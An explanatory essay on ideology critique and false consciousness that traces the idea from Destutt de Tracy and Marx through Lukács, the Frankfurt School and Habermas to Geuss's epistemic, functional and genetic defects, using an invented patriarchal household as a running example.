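# Ideology critique and false consciousness: when values serve the interests of those who instil them

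## What do "ideology", "false consciousness" and "debunking" mean?

Ideology critique is a kind of social criticism. Its practitioners point out a defect in a widely held belief or value and trace the defect to the society around it, usually to the power of some group that gains from it. Karl Marx and Friedrich Engels began the practice in the 1840s. The Frankfurt School, a circle of German philosophers and social scientists, reworked it in the twentieth century, and English-speaking philosophers have taken it up again over the past twenty years or so, often to write about sexism and racism. Critics in this tradition say that people who hold such values against their own interests have false consciousness.

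### One household, four questions

A small invented case can introduce most of the vocabulary. Aytac and Rossi (2023), in *Ideology Critique without Morality*, imagine a patriarchal society in which men keep their power because nearly everyone believes that "father has everyone's best interests at heart". In a version with a single household, Father decides how the family spends its money, when the son leaves school and whom the daughters may marry. His wife and children go along with this because they believe he has their best interests at heart. They believe it because he taught it to them and has repeated it for as long as the children can remember.

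Four questions about this belief are easy to confuse: whether it is true, whom it serves, where it came from, and whether the people who hold it are justified.

The answers vary independently. Father may be a devoted man who goes without a winter coat so that the children can have shoes. Then the belief is true, even though it came from him and gets him obedience. Or he may be a selfish man who never spoke about his motives, but whose children concluded from a few kind acts that he was devoted. Then the belief is false and serves him, but he didn't instil it. A belief that serves father can also serve the children, at least while they are small. A four-year-old who trusts a decent parent's warnings about traffic and hot stoves comes to less harm than one who tests them.

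A person can have a reason that justifies a belief without holding the belief for that reason. Aytac and Rossi borrow this distinction from the epistemologists J. Adam Carter and Robin McKenna. Suppose the eldest daughter has noticed the missing coat. She has a good reason to think well of her father. But if she would think just as well of him had he bought himself three coats, her belief rests on his teaching rather than on what she noticed.

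Aytac and Rossi think the flaw lies in that teaching. Father is judging his own case, like a scholar who referees her own manuscript, and they build a general model of social power on this comparison. In their view, the belief is suspect whether or not it is true, and one can say so without first deciding that patriarchy is unjust. Many other critics of ideology disagree, and think the critique depends on the injustice.

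The belief in the example is about the father's motives, which are a matter of fact, but it sustains the value that a good wife or child defers to him. Philosophers have long disputed whether values can be true or false at all. We don't need to settle that dispute to ask whom the duty to defer serves, who taught it, and whether the people who live by it have any reason of their own to do so.

### The main terms

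"Ideology" has so many uses that, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ideology* (2025), it is doubtful that they share a single concept. The most important division is between a descriptive and a pejorative sense. In the descriptive sense, an ideology is any group's characteristic outlook. A pollster who sorts voters by ideology, or an anthropologist who records what a household believes about fathers, is not finding fault with anyone. In the pejorative sense, an ideology is a set of beliefs, values or social meanings that is defective in some way and helps to sustain domination or injustice. Critics of ideology nearly always mean the pejorative sense when they use the word without an adjective.

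On the pejorative definition, a belief is ideology only if it is defective and helps to keep some people in power. In a police state, the belief that the police will shoot demonstrators helps to keep the regime in power, but if it is accurate and well founded, it isn't ideology. A superstition about ladders is defective, but it isn't ideology either, because it doesn't help anyone stay in power. The philosopher Raymond Geuss distinguished three ways in which beliefs can be defective, which concern how well grounded they are, what they do, and how people came to hold them.

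*Theories of Ideology* (Buchanan and Levinson, 2025) points out that writers who use "ideology" pejoratively tend to assume that a reasonably just society could do without ideologies and would be better off. Those who use the word descriptively can accept that a large and divided society needs ideologies to function. If so, the sensible aim is to curb their worst tendencies.

False consciousness consists of beliefs, values or feelings that misrepresent people's situation or go against their interests, for reasons rooted in their society. If most tenants in a district wrongly believe that the law forbids them to complain, and they believe it because landlords run the only newspaper, a critic could call their belief false consciousness. A man who misreads a train timetable also has a false belief, but his mistake doesn't have a social cause.

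Legitimation is the process by which people come to accept a power relation as rightful, or the story that persuades them to. Rossi (2025), in *What Can Epistemic Normativity Tell Us About Politics?*, sums up the household's story as "father knows best" and describes people as complying with the power of senior men because they believe it. "Legitimate" can mean either that people accept a power or that they ought to. A survey can establish how many people accept it. Rossi argues in *Critical Responsiveness* that such a finding may help to explain or predict events, but doesn't by itself establish whether the ruled have any reason to give their support.

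In philosophy, a debunking argument weakens the justification for a belief or value by explaining how people came to hold it, but leaves open whether the belief is true. "Debunking" is the term most likely to mislead a newcomer, because in ordinary speech, to debunk a story is to show that it is false. Treating a bad origin as proof of falsehood is called the genetic fallacy. The method has a poor reputation, which is partly deserved. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, complains that writers in parts of the humanities and social sciences have misused it for decades by making a surprising guess about the causes of a view, treating the guess as established, and then declaring the view discredited.

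Showing that a belief is false is different from removing its support. If the eldest daughter finds father's bank book and learns that he gambled away the school fees, she has evidence against the belief itself. If an aunt instead tells her that father drilled the sentence into each child at bedtime and sent doubters to bed without supper, she learns nothing either way about his motives, but she can no longer count her siblings' agreement as evidence. She thought they were separate witnesses to his goodness, but they were only repeating his own testimony about himself.

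Epistemologists call the bank book a rebutting defeater and the aunt's story an undercutting defeater. The terms go back to John Pollock, whose standard example is a visitor to a factory who sees red-looking widgets on an assembly line and then learns that a red lamp is shining on them. The widgets may still be red, but the visitor can no longer tell by looking. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* makes the general point that a belief can lose some or all of its justification while remaining true. So after talking to her aunt, the daughter has no grounds to conclude that her father is a bad man, but she does have grounds to suspend judgement until she finds evidence that doesn't come from him, perhaps starting with the missing winter coat.

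### From the cure to the disease

Antoine Destutt de Tracy, who is usually credited with coining "ideology", meant it as a remedy for the kind of thinking that critics now use the word to describe. He was a French cavalry commander who went to prison in October 1792, during the Revolution. Kennedy, in *The secularism of Destutt de Tracy's "Ideology"*, recounts that he spent his time there studying John Locke and Étienne Bonnot de Condillac, philosophers who traced knowledge back to experience. After his release he joined the new Institut National, where he and his colleagues were working on a science of how ideas form. On 20 June 1796 he proposed calling it *idéologie*, from the Greek words for idea and for reasoned account. Head (1984), in *The Ideologues Revisited*, explains that Tracy rejected "metaphysics" because it suggested spirits and first causes. He rejected "psychology" because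 it meant the science of the soul, and he thought it presumptuous to claim any knowledge of the soul.

The method was to break a complex idea down into the simple sensations that composed it. Ideas that could not be broken down this way had no place in scientific discourse, and Tracy and his colleagues expected this to rule out theology, traditional metaphysics and much customary prejudice. Tracy thought that each perception taken singly is true, and that mistakes come from the will, which leads people to see what they want to see and discount what is inconvenient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him as saying that some of our sentiments form in us "a false and blind consciousness" that takes us further from reason, and so from happiness. Ideology was meant to help people distinguish those sentiments from the ones that guide them well.

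Tracy, the first theorist of ideology, wanted to free people from beliefs that others had instilled in them, but he also planned what they would believe afterwards. According to McGrath (2024), in *The Insidious Ambiguity of "Ideology"*, he expected the new science to replace theology as the highest branch of knowledge and to provide the foundation for the art of regulating society. Kennedy describes an essay on how to give a people its morality, in which Tracy advised the legislator to stop paying priests and to keep them out of education. After ten years of this, Tracy promised, "everyone will think like the professor, without his having said a word".

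Tracy helped oversee the curriculum of the new state secondary schools, but when Kennedy read letters in which the teachers described their courses, he found few who used the word "ideology". Napoleon made it famous as an insult. In 1801, while courting Catholic opinion, he publicly attacked "windbags and ideologues". In 1812 he told his Council of State that ideology, a "shadowy metaphysics", was to blame for the misfortunes of France, although Tracy had chosen the word to get away from metaphysics.

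Marx read Tracy's *Elements of Ideology* and took notes on it in 1844. He and Engels were as scornful of ideologists as Napoleon had been, but for a different reason. They used the word for people who work with ideas for a living, such as priests and philosophers, and who therefore come to think that ideas direct society. Marx and Engels held that the way a society produces its goods shapes what its members think more than their ideas shape society. In a letter of 1893 Engels wrote that the ideologist thinks consciously, "but with a false consciousness", because he does not know the real forces that move him. Within a century of Tracy's proposal, the word he had introduced for a remedy for mistaken thinking had come to mean a kind of mistaken thinking.

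Engels's version of false consciousness is narrower than the one in common use today. As McGrath observes, the thoughts of Engels's ideologist may be true. The ideologist is wrong about where they came from. Aytac and Rossi likewise separate false beliefs about society from false beliefs about why one holds one's beliefs. The daughter who is sure she worked out for herself that her father is good is mistaken in Engels's way, even if he is good.

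### Why most of the hungry do not steal

Engels was writing about professional thinkers, but later Marxists worried more about workers. They expected an economic crisis as large as the one in Germany after 1929 to drive the poor to the left. Instead, the Nazi vote rose from 800,000 in 1928 to 6.4 million in 1930 and 13 million in the summer of 1932, according to the psychoanalyst and Marxist Reich (1946) in *Ideology as Material Power*, the opening chapter of *The Mass Psychology of Fascism*. He cites an estimate that about three million of the 1930 Nazi voters were working people.

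Reich thought his fellow Marxists should have been asking why most hungry people do not steal and most exploited people do not strike. When workers on starvation wages do strike or steal bread, their hunger explains it without any need for psychology. Reich looked for the answer in people's character, which forms in early childhood to suit the society around them and changes far more slowly than the economy does. People may therefore go on feeling and acting in ways that no longer fit their circumstances, and that make those circumstances worse.

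The question is a good one, but it can lead us to assume that people who put up with a bad arrangement must in some sense believe in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes the obvious objection that false consciousness was supposed to explain the absence of revolt, so that absence can't also be the evidence that people have it. A worker who thinks her wage is outrageous may still keep working, because strikes fail and strikers lose their jobs. Reich's voters fit this objection less well than a silent workforce would, since fear of being fired hardly explains three million ballots. But those ballots don't show that the voters were content with the existing order, which the Nazis were promising to sweep away.

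Reich asked his question about other people, who might ask a different one about themselves. Suppose the eldest daughter is now grown up and has heard her aunt's story. She knows how she came to trust her father and, with that trust, to believe that a good daughter obeys. She has learned that a value she has lived by serves the person who gave it to her, but not that he is a bad man or that obedience is wrong. What should she do about that value, and what should anyone do who finds out the same about a value of their own?

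## How did Marxists and the Frankfurt School explain values that serve the powerful?

The eldest daughter could trace her belief to the man who taught it to her. Most people who hold values that suit the powerful have no such obvious teacher, so Marxists had to explain how these values spread through a whole society. Over about a century they produced several explanations, which are easy to confuse. The remedy depends on which one is right. If schools and newspapers spread a value, the people who hold it can look for other schools and newspapers. But better newspapers won't do much to correct a wrong impression that everyone gets from buying and selling things every day.

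Marx left three explanations, two of them in manuscripts that he and Engels wrote in the 1840s and one in *Capital* (1867).

### Thinkers who overrate thought

Marx, in *The German Ideology*, which he wrote with Engels in 1845 and 1846, attacked the Young Hegelians, a group of philosophers who believed that false ideas held the Germans captive and that criticism would free them. Marx and Engels thought this was absurd. They asked why clever people should believe that ideas run the world, and found the answer in how such people earn their living. Set out in steps, the argument is roughly this:

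1. Once a society produces enough, it can support people who do nothing but think, preach, teach or draft laws.
2. These people work on ideas all day, mostly ideas that earlier thinkers left them, and have little to do with the farms and workshops that feed them.
3. People tend to overrate the kind of work they do themselves.
4. So lawyers, politicians and philosophers tend to believe that ideas develop on their own and direct the rest of society.

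Marx and Engels leave the third premise more or less implicit, but their argument depends on it. They give the example of a historian who finds a crude division of labour in ancient India and Egypt alongside a religion of caste, and concludes that caste produced the division of labour. They think the division of labour produced caste. They add that any shopkeeper can distinguish what a man claims to be from what he is, but historians believe whatever the people of an age believed about themselves.

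Nearly fifty years later, Engels returned to the subject in *Engels to Franz Mehring*, the letter to a socialist historian, dated 14 July 1893, that contains the phrase "false consciousness". He attributed false consciousness to "the so-called thinker", who doesn't know his real motives and therefore imagines others. This thinker takes his material from his predecessors without asking whether it has any source outside thought. To him, Rousseau's victory over Montesquieu is an event inside political theory, and Adam Smith's victory over the mercantilists, who wanted states to manage trade for their own enrichment, is just the moment when people got economics right. If that were so, Engels pointed out, Richard the Lionheart and Philip Augustus could have introduced free trade instead of going on crusade, and spared Europe five hundred years of misery.

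Engels was describing a thinker who is mistaken about where his ideas came from, not a worker whom the rich have deceived. Such a mistake doesn't make an idea bad. A judge may wrongly believe that contract law grew out of pure reason, and the law may still be good, though he has one less ground for thinking so.

In the same letter Engels admitted that he and Marx had been so keen to derive ideas from economic facts that they had neglected how the ideas come about. Michael Rosen and other critics have made this gap central to their case against the theory.

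### Who owns the printing presses

The other explanation in *The German Ideology* is about which ideas circulate. It starts from property:

1. The class that owns the means of material production also controls what Marx and Engels call the "means of mental production".
2. The members of that class see society from their own position, and their ideas express the relations that put them in charge.
3. They regulate which ideas people produce and pass on.
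4. So the ideas of the ruling class are the ruling ideas of the age.

For example, when the king, the aristocracy and the bourgeoisie (the owners of capital) are fighting for control of a country, the separation of powers becomes the dominant doctrine, and people describe it as an eternal law.

This argument establishes at most which ideas people hear. To conclude that people also believe them, we need another premise, perhaps that anyone who hears one set of ideas often enough, and hears few others, will come to accept it. Marx and Engels don't defend such a premise, and scholars now dispute whether they held it.

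Marx and Engels explain why the ruling ideas sound so high-minded. A class that wants to take power needs to present its interest as everyone's, so it has to put its ideas in universal terms. Under the aristocracy people talked of honour and loyalty, which suited a society of lords and retainers, while the bourgeoisie talked of freedom and equality. Marx wrote in a marginal note about the illusion of common interests that "in the beginning this illusion is true". He and Engels thought that when the French bourgeoisie overthrew the aristocracy, its interest really was close to that of the other classes outside the nobility. Its victory let many poorer people rise, though only by becoming bourgeois themselves. The conflict between the new rulers and everyone else sharpened later.

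This makes it harder to infer what a value is worth from whom it serves. A French stonemason of 1789 who learned that equality before the law would greatly benefit merchants would have had no reason to give up that value, because it benefited him too. His grandson, who had equality before the law but no bread, might have thought that the merchants had gained more from it. The value was the same, but it served fewer of the grandson's interests than it had of his grandfather's.

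### Why a day's wage looks like pay for the whole day

The explanation in *Capital* doesn't require anyone to deceive anyone else. In a market economy, weavers and farmers don't agree in advance on how much of each thing to make. They find out whether anyone wanted their work when they try to sell the product. Their relations with each other therefore appear to them as facts about things, such as a fall in the price of linen that leaves weavers in another town hungry. People come to treat the value of linen as a property of the cloth, like its weight, although it depends entirely on how they have organised their work. Marx called this the fetishism of commodities (things people make for sale) and compared it to religion, in which people treat the products of their own minds as independent beings.

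Rubin, a Soviet economist of the 1920s, argued that in a commodity economy, relations between producers inevitably take the form of relations between things, as well as looking like them. He thought that the common reading of fetishism, as a mistake that a good economics lesson could correct, missed this half of Marx's point. A weaver who learned from *Capital* how fetishism works would still have to sell her linen at the market price.

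The Hungarian philosopher Georg Lukács (1920), in *Class Consciousness*, pointed to a similar illusion about wages that Marx had described. Suppose that a spinner works twelve hours a day, and that in six of them she adds as much value to the cotton as her wage is worth. On Marx's theory, she works the other six hours for nothing. But because her employer pays her by the day, all twelve hours look paid. Under slavery, by contrast, even the hours in which a slave produces his own keep look unpaid. The form of the spinner's pay misleads both her and her employer, without anyone needing to lie to her.

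If all twelve hours look paid, then "a fair day's wage for a fair day's work" seems to be all a worker could justly ask, so a mistake about which hours are paid gives rise to a moral value. The argument's weak point is its claim that six of the hours are unpaid, which depends on Marx's view that labour is the source of value. Most economists now reject that view. Someone who rejects it can still accept that prices hide the human arrangements behind them, but they need another way to show that the spinner is getting less than she thinks.

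Marx never called fetishism ideology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the word appears only a handful of times in *Capital*, where it refers to political economists and others who work with ideas for a living. Many later Marxists have nonetheless treated fetishism as the most developed version of his theory of ideology.

### Did Marx have a theory of ideology?

Marx and Engels may never have had a theory of ideology. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they never set one out, and scholars have built one for them by combining their scattered remarks about ideology with what they wrote about the social origin of ideas in general, the ruling ideas, or fetishism. These reconstructions conflict. If ideology is whatever any class thinks because of its position, then workers have an ideology too, in the descriptive sense, so ideology can't consist only of the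 ideas that keep the ruling class in power.

According to the textbook theory, workers have an interest in overturning the society that exploits them, but don't do so because the ruling class spreads, and benefits from, a false picture of that society. In *Ideology and Self-Emancipation*, the political theorist William Clare Roberts (2024) calls this account "worthless" and denies that Marx and Engels ever held it. In his account, the Young Hegelians thought that false ideas kept people in chains, and Marx and Engels wrote *The German Ideology* to make fun of them. When Marx and Engels say that the thoughts of the dominated are subject to those of the ruling class, he takes them to mean only that the rulers own the presses and run the universities, while everyone else has to cope with censorship, illiteracy and exhaustion.

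He also notes that the manuscripts lay in the archives of the German Social Democratic Party until 1923, and that the whole text did not appear until 1932. Lenin never saw it, and Lukács had written his main work on class consciousness without it. So the people who made false consciousness into a theory about workers could not have taken it from these manuscripts.

*The German Ideology* also supports Roberts. Marx and Engels write that for the mass of people, the proletariat, the philosophers' notions "do not exist", and that if workers ever had such notions, such as religion, circumstances dissolved them long ago. This was a rash claim, since many workers in the 1840s went to church. But since Marx and Engels believed it, they can hardly have been trying to explain why workers accept the ideas of their rulers.

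Engels's letter to Mehring is harder to reconcile with Roberts's view. Mehring had written about the patriotic legends surrounding the Prussian monarchy, and Engels told him that destroying those legends, though not strictly necessary for abolishing the monarchy, was one of the most effective levers for doing so. The monarchy, he wrote, "screens class domination". He also complained about critics who assumed that he and Marx, because they traced ideas to economic causes, must think ideas have no effects. Roberts seems to be right about what the two men meant by "ideology", and right that they did not blame the absence of revolution on workers' false beliefs. But he goes too far in denying that they saw the ruling ideas as a useful weapon of class rule, since by 1893, at least, Engels thought some of them were.

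### From the philosopher to the worker

The idea of the deceived worker entered Marxist theory through a dispute about tactics. After large strikes by Russian workers in the 1890s, some socialists concluded that the party should only help workers win better wages. Lenin's pamphlet *What Is To Be Done?* (1902) argued that this would leave workers under their employers' influence. Lenin thought that workers relying only on their own efforts would get no further than forming trade unions, fighting employers and pressing for labour laws. Socialist theory had come from educated members of the propertied classes, including Marx and Engels. He also held that a class society has room for only two ideologies, bourgeois and socialist, and that bourgeois ideology is older, is more fully developed and has far more means of dissemination. If socialists left workers alone, they would therefore drift towards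 bourgeois ideology, so socialist consciousness had to reach them "from without".

Lenin used "ideology" in the descriptive sense here, since he applied it to his own side too. As evidence he quoted the German socialist Karl Kautsky, whose opponents had pointed out that England, the most advanced capitalist country, seemed furthest from socialism. Kautsky answered that capitalism creates the conditions for socialism but doesn't give people the idea of it.

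Lenin's weakest premise is that there are only two ideologies. A page later, he reports that German workers were split among Catholic, monarchist, liberal and socialist unions. He can keep the number at two only by counting everything that isn't socialist as bourgeois. By that count, any worker who doubts the party's line is serving the employers, whatever her reasons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this assumption led to the later habit of calling the party line "class consciousness" and every departure from it "false consciousness".

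Roberts reads Lenin more kindly than most people do. Lenin didn't despise workers, and he complained about intellectuals who thought factory gossip was enough for workers to read. In Roberts's view, he had noticed a real conflict between workers' interest in getting free and their interest in getting by. To fight the tsar, a worker had to risk her job, her home and perhaps her life for something distant and uncertain. A worker who decides to keep her job because she has children to feed need not be wrong about anything, and she may agree with everything the revolutionaries say. If this conflict is what explains false consciousness, then "false" is a poor word for it.

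Lukács turned Lenin's tactical argument into a philosophical one. He had been commissioner for education in the short-lived Hungarian soviet republic of 1919, and wrote his essay on class consciousness the year after it fell. He cites Engels's letter about the thinker, but he writes about the consciousness with which people in general make history. He also introduces a new standard for calling that consciousness false. The standard is the consciousness of the class, meaning what people in a typical position in the system of production, such as wage workers, would think and feel if they could grasp their position, the interests that arise from it, and how both bear on society as a whole. Lukács calls this consciousness "imputed" because the theorist ascribes it to the class based on its position.

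On Lukács's definition, class consciousness is therefore neither the sum nor the average of what the members of the class think. Suppose that ninety-five of a mill's hundred weavers want another penny an hour and five want a revolution. We could not infer the weavers' class consciousness from this count, even if all hundred agreed. Lukács insists that imputed consciousness is more than a fiction, because it explains the long and painful course of the workers' movement, with its defeats and fresh starts. But a theory that treats every success as progress towards the imputed consciousness, and every failure as falling short of it, can explain any history.

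The account is more persuasive about the bourgeoisie. Lukács thought that capitalist economists couldn't solve the problem of recurring crises, even though a solution existed, because accepting it meant looking at society from another class's standpoint. He thought their beliefs were justified, in a sense, by their position in society, but false because nobody could see the whole of society from that position. He did not accuse them of stupidity or bad faith. The workers' case was different because they had two sets of interests. A wage rise might be a step towards their final goal, or it might hide that goal from them. Lukács called it opportunism when socialists mistook the workers' present state of mind for their class consciousness.

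Someone has to decide whether a class's consciousness is correct, and Lukács assigned that role to the Communist Party, which he described as the organised form of correct class consciousness. Theorists of ideology have struggled ever since with the question of what could entitle a party, or anyone else, to overrule people about their own interests.

Roberts thinks Lukács assumes without argument that workers make the entire social world, and that once they realise this they will know how to remake it. On this view, if they go wrong, they hadn't fully realised it. The result, Roberts says, is a morality of self-sacrifice for party members. He thinks this is mistaken about why freedom is valuable, since people want to be free so that they can get on with their lives, and a revolution that takes up their whole lives defeats that purpose.

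In *Marxism as Idealism?* (2024), a reply to Roberts, Jensen Suther defends Lukács on this point. On Suther's reading, class consciousness is a worker's awareness of what her own interests would require, so it doesn't compete with them. She wants to direct her own life, and the wage system appears to let her, because she may choose her employer and spend her pay as she likes. But she has to sell her working day to somebody in order to live. When she sees that "a fair day's wages" can't deliver what she wanted from it, she has her own reason to want the wage system abolished and doesn't need a party to supply one.

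This is a better view than the one Roberts attacks, but it works only if a worker's immediate interest cannot be met under capitalism. Suther follows Marx in holding that a fair wage is structurally impossible under capitalism, an economic claim that a worker could reasonably doubt. If her union won her a shorter week, a pension and a month's holiday, and she found that she could direct her life quite well, Suther would have to say that she had misunderstood what freedom is. It would then be hard to tell whether he was describing her interest or proposing a different one.

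### Consent and institutions

Antonio Gramsci, the Italian communist leader whom Mussolini's government imprisoned in 1926, drew something quite different from Lenin. As Roberts reconstructs Gramsci's theory of hegemony, a ruling class wins the resignation, and sometimes the consent, of the dominated as long as it provides fairly steady material gains or can convincingly pretend to. It also wins the active support of groups that might otherwise stand aside. Gramsci also took ideology, in the descriptive sense, to be more than a set of thoughts. Marx had written in 1859 of the ideological forms "in which" people become conscious of social conflict and fight it out. Gramsci translated this as the terrain "on which" they do so, and he had in mind the institutions of civil society, such as parties, churches and newspapers. On his account, consent can be quite sensible. A mechanic who thinks well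 of the company because his pay has gone up every year for a decade may have nothing to learn from a critic of ideology, though he will probably think less well of the company when the rises stop.

In a 1970 essay, the French philosopher Louis Althusser asked how a capitalist society renews itself, since it needs each generation to be both able and willing to do the work. Police and courts can force people to obey, but they can't watch every worker. Althusser argued that the state also works through "ideological state apparatuses", including schools, churches, families and the press. These institutions form people by addressing them in a role. In his famous example, a policeman shouts "Hey, you there!" in the street, and the person who turns round has accepted that the call was meant for her. Roberts gives more everyday examples, such as a person who begins a sentence with "As a student,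 I ...". By the time she asks whether students ought to defer to professors, she is already thinking as a student. The usual objection is that if institutions reliably produce the people capitalism needs, rebels are hard to explain. Roberts prefers a revision by the sociologist Göran Therborn, who pointed out that people also address each other. A boss may see her employees very differently from how they see themselves.

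### Wanting the wrong things

The Frankfurt School formed around the Institute for Social Research, which Max Horkheimer directed from the beginning of the 1930s. Horkheimer's early writings kept many of Lukács's ideas. He argued that everyone's actions together produce the social world, but because nobody planned it, it looks like a fact of nature. People therefore accept its basic terms and try to do well within them. They take satisfaction in performing their tasks and courageously doing their duty, even when they complain about particular abuses. On this account, a sense of duty keeps people attached to an arrangement they could change together if they saw that it was theirs to change.

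Horkheimer disagreed with Lukács about who was likely to see through ideology. Roberts quotes his remark that the proletariat's situation is no "guarantee of correct knowledge". Workers were divided among themselves, and the world looked as misleading to them as it did to everyone else. By 1937, with Hitler four years in power, this was difficult to deny. But it left critical theorists without a class to speak for, and Horkheimer could only say that they should try to narrow the distance between their own insight and the oppressed people they hoped to serve.

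Max Horkheimer and Theodor Adorno spent the war years in American exile, where they came to think that prosperity could bind people to a society as firmly as fear. In *Dialectic of Enlightenment* they argued that people's inner loyalty to the system corresponds very precisely to their standard of living. Their examples of reliable people are the manager and Dagwood, the put-upon office worker of the American comic strip. Someone who goes hungry after once having had good prospects is stigmatized, they wrote, because society treats being an outsider as about the worst guilt there is. A comic strip is weak evidence for a very precise correspondence, but the remark about guilt is perceptive. If everyone around a poor man treats his poverty as his own fault, he may come to agree, and then he will not readily conclude that someone else is responsible.

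In a 1954 essay, Adorno defined ideology as consciousness that is objectively necessary and at the same time false. "Necessary" means that the way a society works gives rise to the belief, so nobody has to lie to produce it. For example, a worker and an employer may each refuse the other's terms, and the law treats them as equals, so people understandably think of their contract as free and fair. The belief is false because the employer can wait for a better offer, while the worker needs this week's wages to eat. Adorno thought critics should take the ideal of free and fair exchange seriously and hold society to it. He saw little point in an ideology critique of Nazi doctrine, because it was hardly presented as true and relied on threats and the promise of spoils, which left critics no ideal to hold anyone to.

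If Adorno is right, learning that a value is ideological is sometimes a reason to demand more of it. The stonemason's grandson, offered equality before the law, could ask for equality in other things too.

Herbert Marcuse, another of the exiles, applied the idea of falsehood to what people want. In *One-Dimensional Man* (1964) he called a need false if particular social interests impose it on people to repress them, and if it perpetuates toil, aggression, misery and injustice. He thought most of the prevailing needs in America were of this kind, including the need to have fun and consume as advertisements recommend. Satisfying a false need may make someone perfectly happy. Marcuse accepted that all human needs beyond the biological ones are products of history, so a social origin alone couldn't make a need false. He thought only the vital needs, for food, clothing and housing at the level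 a society can attain, had an unqualified claim to satisfaction.

Marcuse held that people must ultimately decide for themselves which of their needs are false, but that their answer counts only if they are free to give it, which they are not while advertisers and employers manipulate them. Consider a man who works overtime every Saturday so that he can replace his car every two years. Marcuse would ask who taught him to want a new car, whether wanting it keeps him at work on Saturdays, and whether he would still want it if he were free. We can investigate the first two questions, but nobody can answer the third until the man is free. Marcuse asked how people who have been so effectively dominated could create the conditions of their own freedom, but he had no good answer. The man could fairly object that this reasoning lets Marcuse dismiss anything he says about what he wants.

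If the spinner was mistaken, she was mistaken about a fact, and somebody who understood wages could in principle correct her. The man with the car already knows what it costs and how many Saturdays it takes, and no science of production can show that he ought not to want it. Once critics turned from beliefs about how society works to needs and values, they needed another standard. The Frankfurt School looked for it in reflection, meaning what people would endorse if they could examine their own wants and the forces that shaped them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these writers were also motivated by a growing view that science, as usually understood, was part of the problem, because it encouraged people to treat society as a thing to calculate and manage. The new standard let them criticise far more than Marx could, but it also made their criticisms much harder to check.

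### A discussion without threats

Jürgen Habermas, the leading figure of the school's second generation, tried to make reflection into something more like a public procedure. In *Legitimation Crisis* (1973) he proposed asking how a society's members would have interpreted their needs, and which norms they would have accepted as justified, if they had settled these matters together in discussion, with adequate knowledge of their circumstances. In this discussion, everyone affected by a norm may speak, question any claim and say what they need. Nobody can threaten or bribe anyone, and the better argument decides. If people follow a norm they would have rejected in such a discussion, they accept it because of somebody's power over them.

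The test has an advantage over Marcuse's in that the critic doesn't need a list of true needs or a theory of what workers must really want. The participants are supposed to work that out themselves. But nobody has held such a discussion, so the critic still has to guess how it would turn out. Geuss doubts that the members of every society are already committed to judging their norms this way.

Marx and Engels mocked philosophers who took an ideal from existing society, such as voluntary exchange among equals, and hoped to bring it about by changing people's minds. Roberts thinks Habermas revives this project under the name of ideology critique. He would rather study who can do what to whom, and with what consequences. Suther agrees that Habermas offers the wrong model but denies that Lukács's ideas lead to Habermas's. On Suther's reading of Lukács, people discover that a value is defective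 by trying to live by it and failing, without first needing to imagine a perfect conversation.

The eldest daughter might get some use out of both suggestions. She can't hold Habermas's discussion about whether a good daughter obeys, because her father controls the money and would be in the room. But she can talk to her sisters and her aunt when he is out, and notice whether they still defend the duty to obey. She can also ask how obedience has worked out for the sister who married the man their father chose.

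## What are Geuss's three ways for a value to be ideological?

Suppose the eldest daughter does get her sisters together while their father is out. They all object to the duty to obey him, for different reasons. One says he talks as if daughters obeyed by a law of nature, and there is no such law. Another says the duty keeps him in control of the money. The youngest says they believe in the duty only because he used to send doubters to bed without supper.

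Raymond Geuss, a philosopher who taught at Cambridge, sorted complaints like these into three kinds of defect in *The Idea of a Critical Theory* (1981). He called them epistemic, functional and genetic, and writers on ideology still use his classification. In *Professor Benhabib and Jürgen Habermas* (2019), Geuss recalled that he had wanted to rehabilitate the concept of ideology because he thought its critics were confusing different senses of the word. He considered the 1981 book a "huge failure" on his own terms, partly because careful readers, including Richard Rorty, took him to be discrediting the concept. Their mistake is understandable, since the book makes each kind of defect look harder to establish than Marxists had supposed.

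### Mistakes about what supports a belief

A belief has an epistemic defect when the people who hold it are wrong about what kind of belief it is or what supports it. Geuss describes several versions of this defect, and we can find an example of each in the household.

People may take a value judgement for a statement of fact. When a father remarks that a headstrong girl isn't quite normal, he sounds like a doctor reporting a finding, so his daughters don't ask for his reasons. They might ask if he said he would like them to do as they are told.

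The family may also mistake a social arrangement for a natural one. The law puts their money in the father's name. Parliament could change that law next year, but the family accepts it as if nobody could change it.

Or they may mistake one person's interest for everyone's. Father turns down a better house in another town "for the good of the family", although only he would have had a longer walk to work. This example fits the heading a little awkwardly, because it is a false belief about who gains.

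In the last version, the belief is true, but people don't see that holding it helped make it true. Everyone in the house thinks the girls are hopeless with money, so nobody lets them handle any, and at thirty the second daughter has never paid a bill and would make a mess of it. Geuss saw nothing wrong with holding a self-fulfilling belief, as long as people know it is self-fulfilling. The father's mistake is to give the belief as his reason for controlling the money, as if the girls would have been hopeless anyway. Buchanan and Levinson describe the same loop in a whole society. People who think women inferior treat them accordingly, which affects how women act and see themselves, and the result seems to confirm the belief.

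### What the duty does and why people hold it

A belief or value has a functional defect when it helps to support or legitimize domination. Obedience seems an easy case, because a father can control his daughters without force as long as they think they ought to obey him.

But every household restrains its members, and the rule that keeps a four-year-old off the road also upholds the father's authority. Someone who objects to obedience because of its effects needs a view about how much restraint is legitimate. Marcuse called restraint beyond that level "surplus repression". According to *Ideal Speech*, a review in the London Review of Books, this is why Geuss found that functional criticism depends on the other two kinds.

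In *Real Interests, Well-Being, and Ideology Critique*, Gilabert uses much of Geuss's scheme but avoids the word "function". Saying that obedience has the function of keeping father in power can suggest that it exists because it keeps him there. That would be a functional explanation, which needs its own evidence. Gilabert claims only that ideological attitudes have a stabilising effect, which is easier to show.

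A genetic defect lies in how people came to hold a value, and especially in their motives for holding it. Geuss was interested in motives that people couldn't admit to themselves without losing their reason to hold the value. The best example is Nietzsche's claim that Christianity grew out of hatred, envy, resentment and weakness. If he was right, Christians would have to condemn those motives by their own standards, because they teach that one shouldn't act from hatred or envy. In the household, a grandmother who obeyed her husband for fifty years might now recommend obedience to the girls as selfless love. If her real motive is that she can't bear to see them have an easier life than she had, she could hardly admit it and go on recommending obedience as selfless love.

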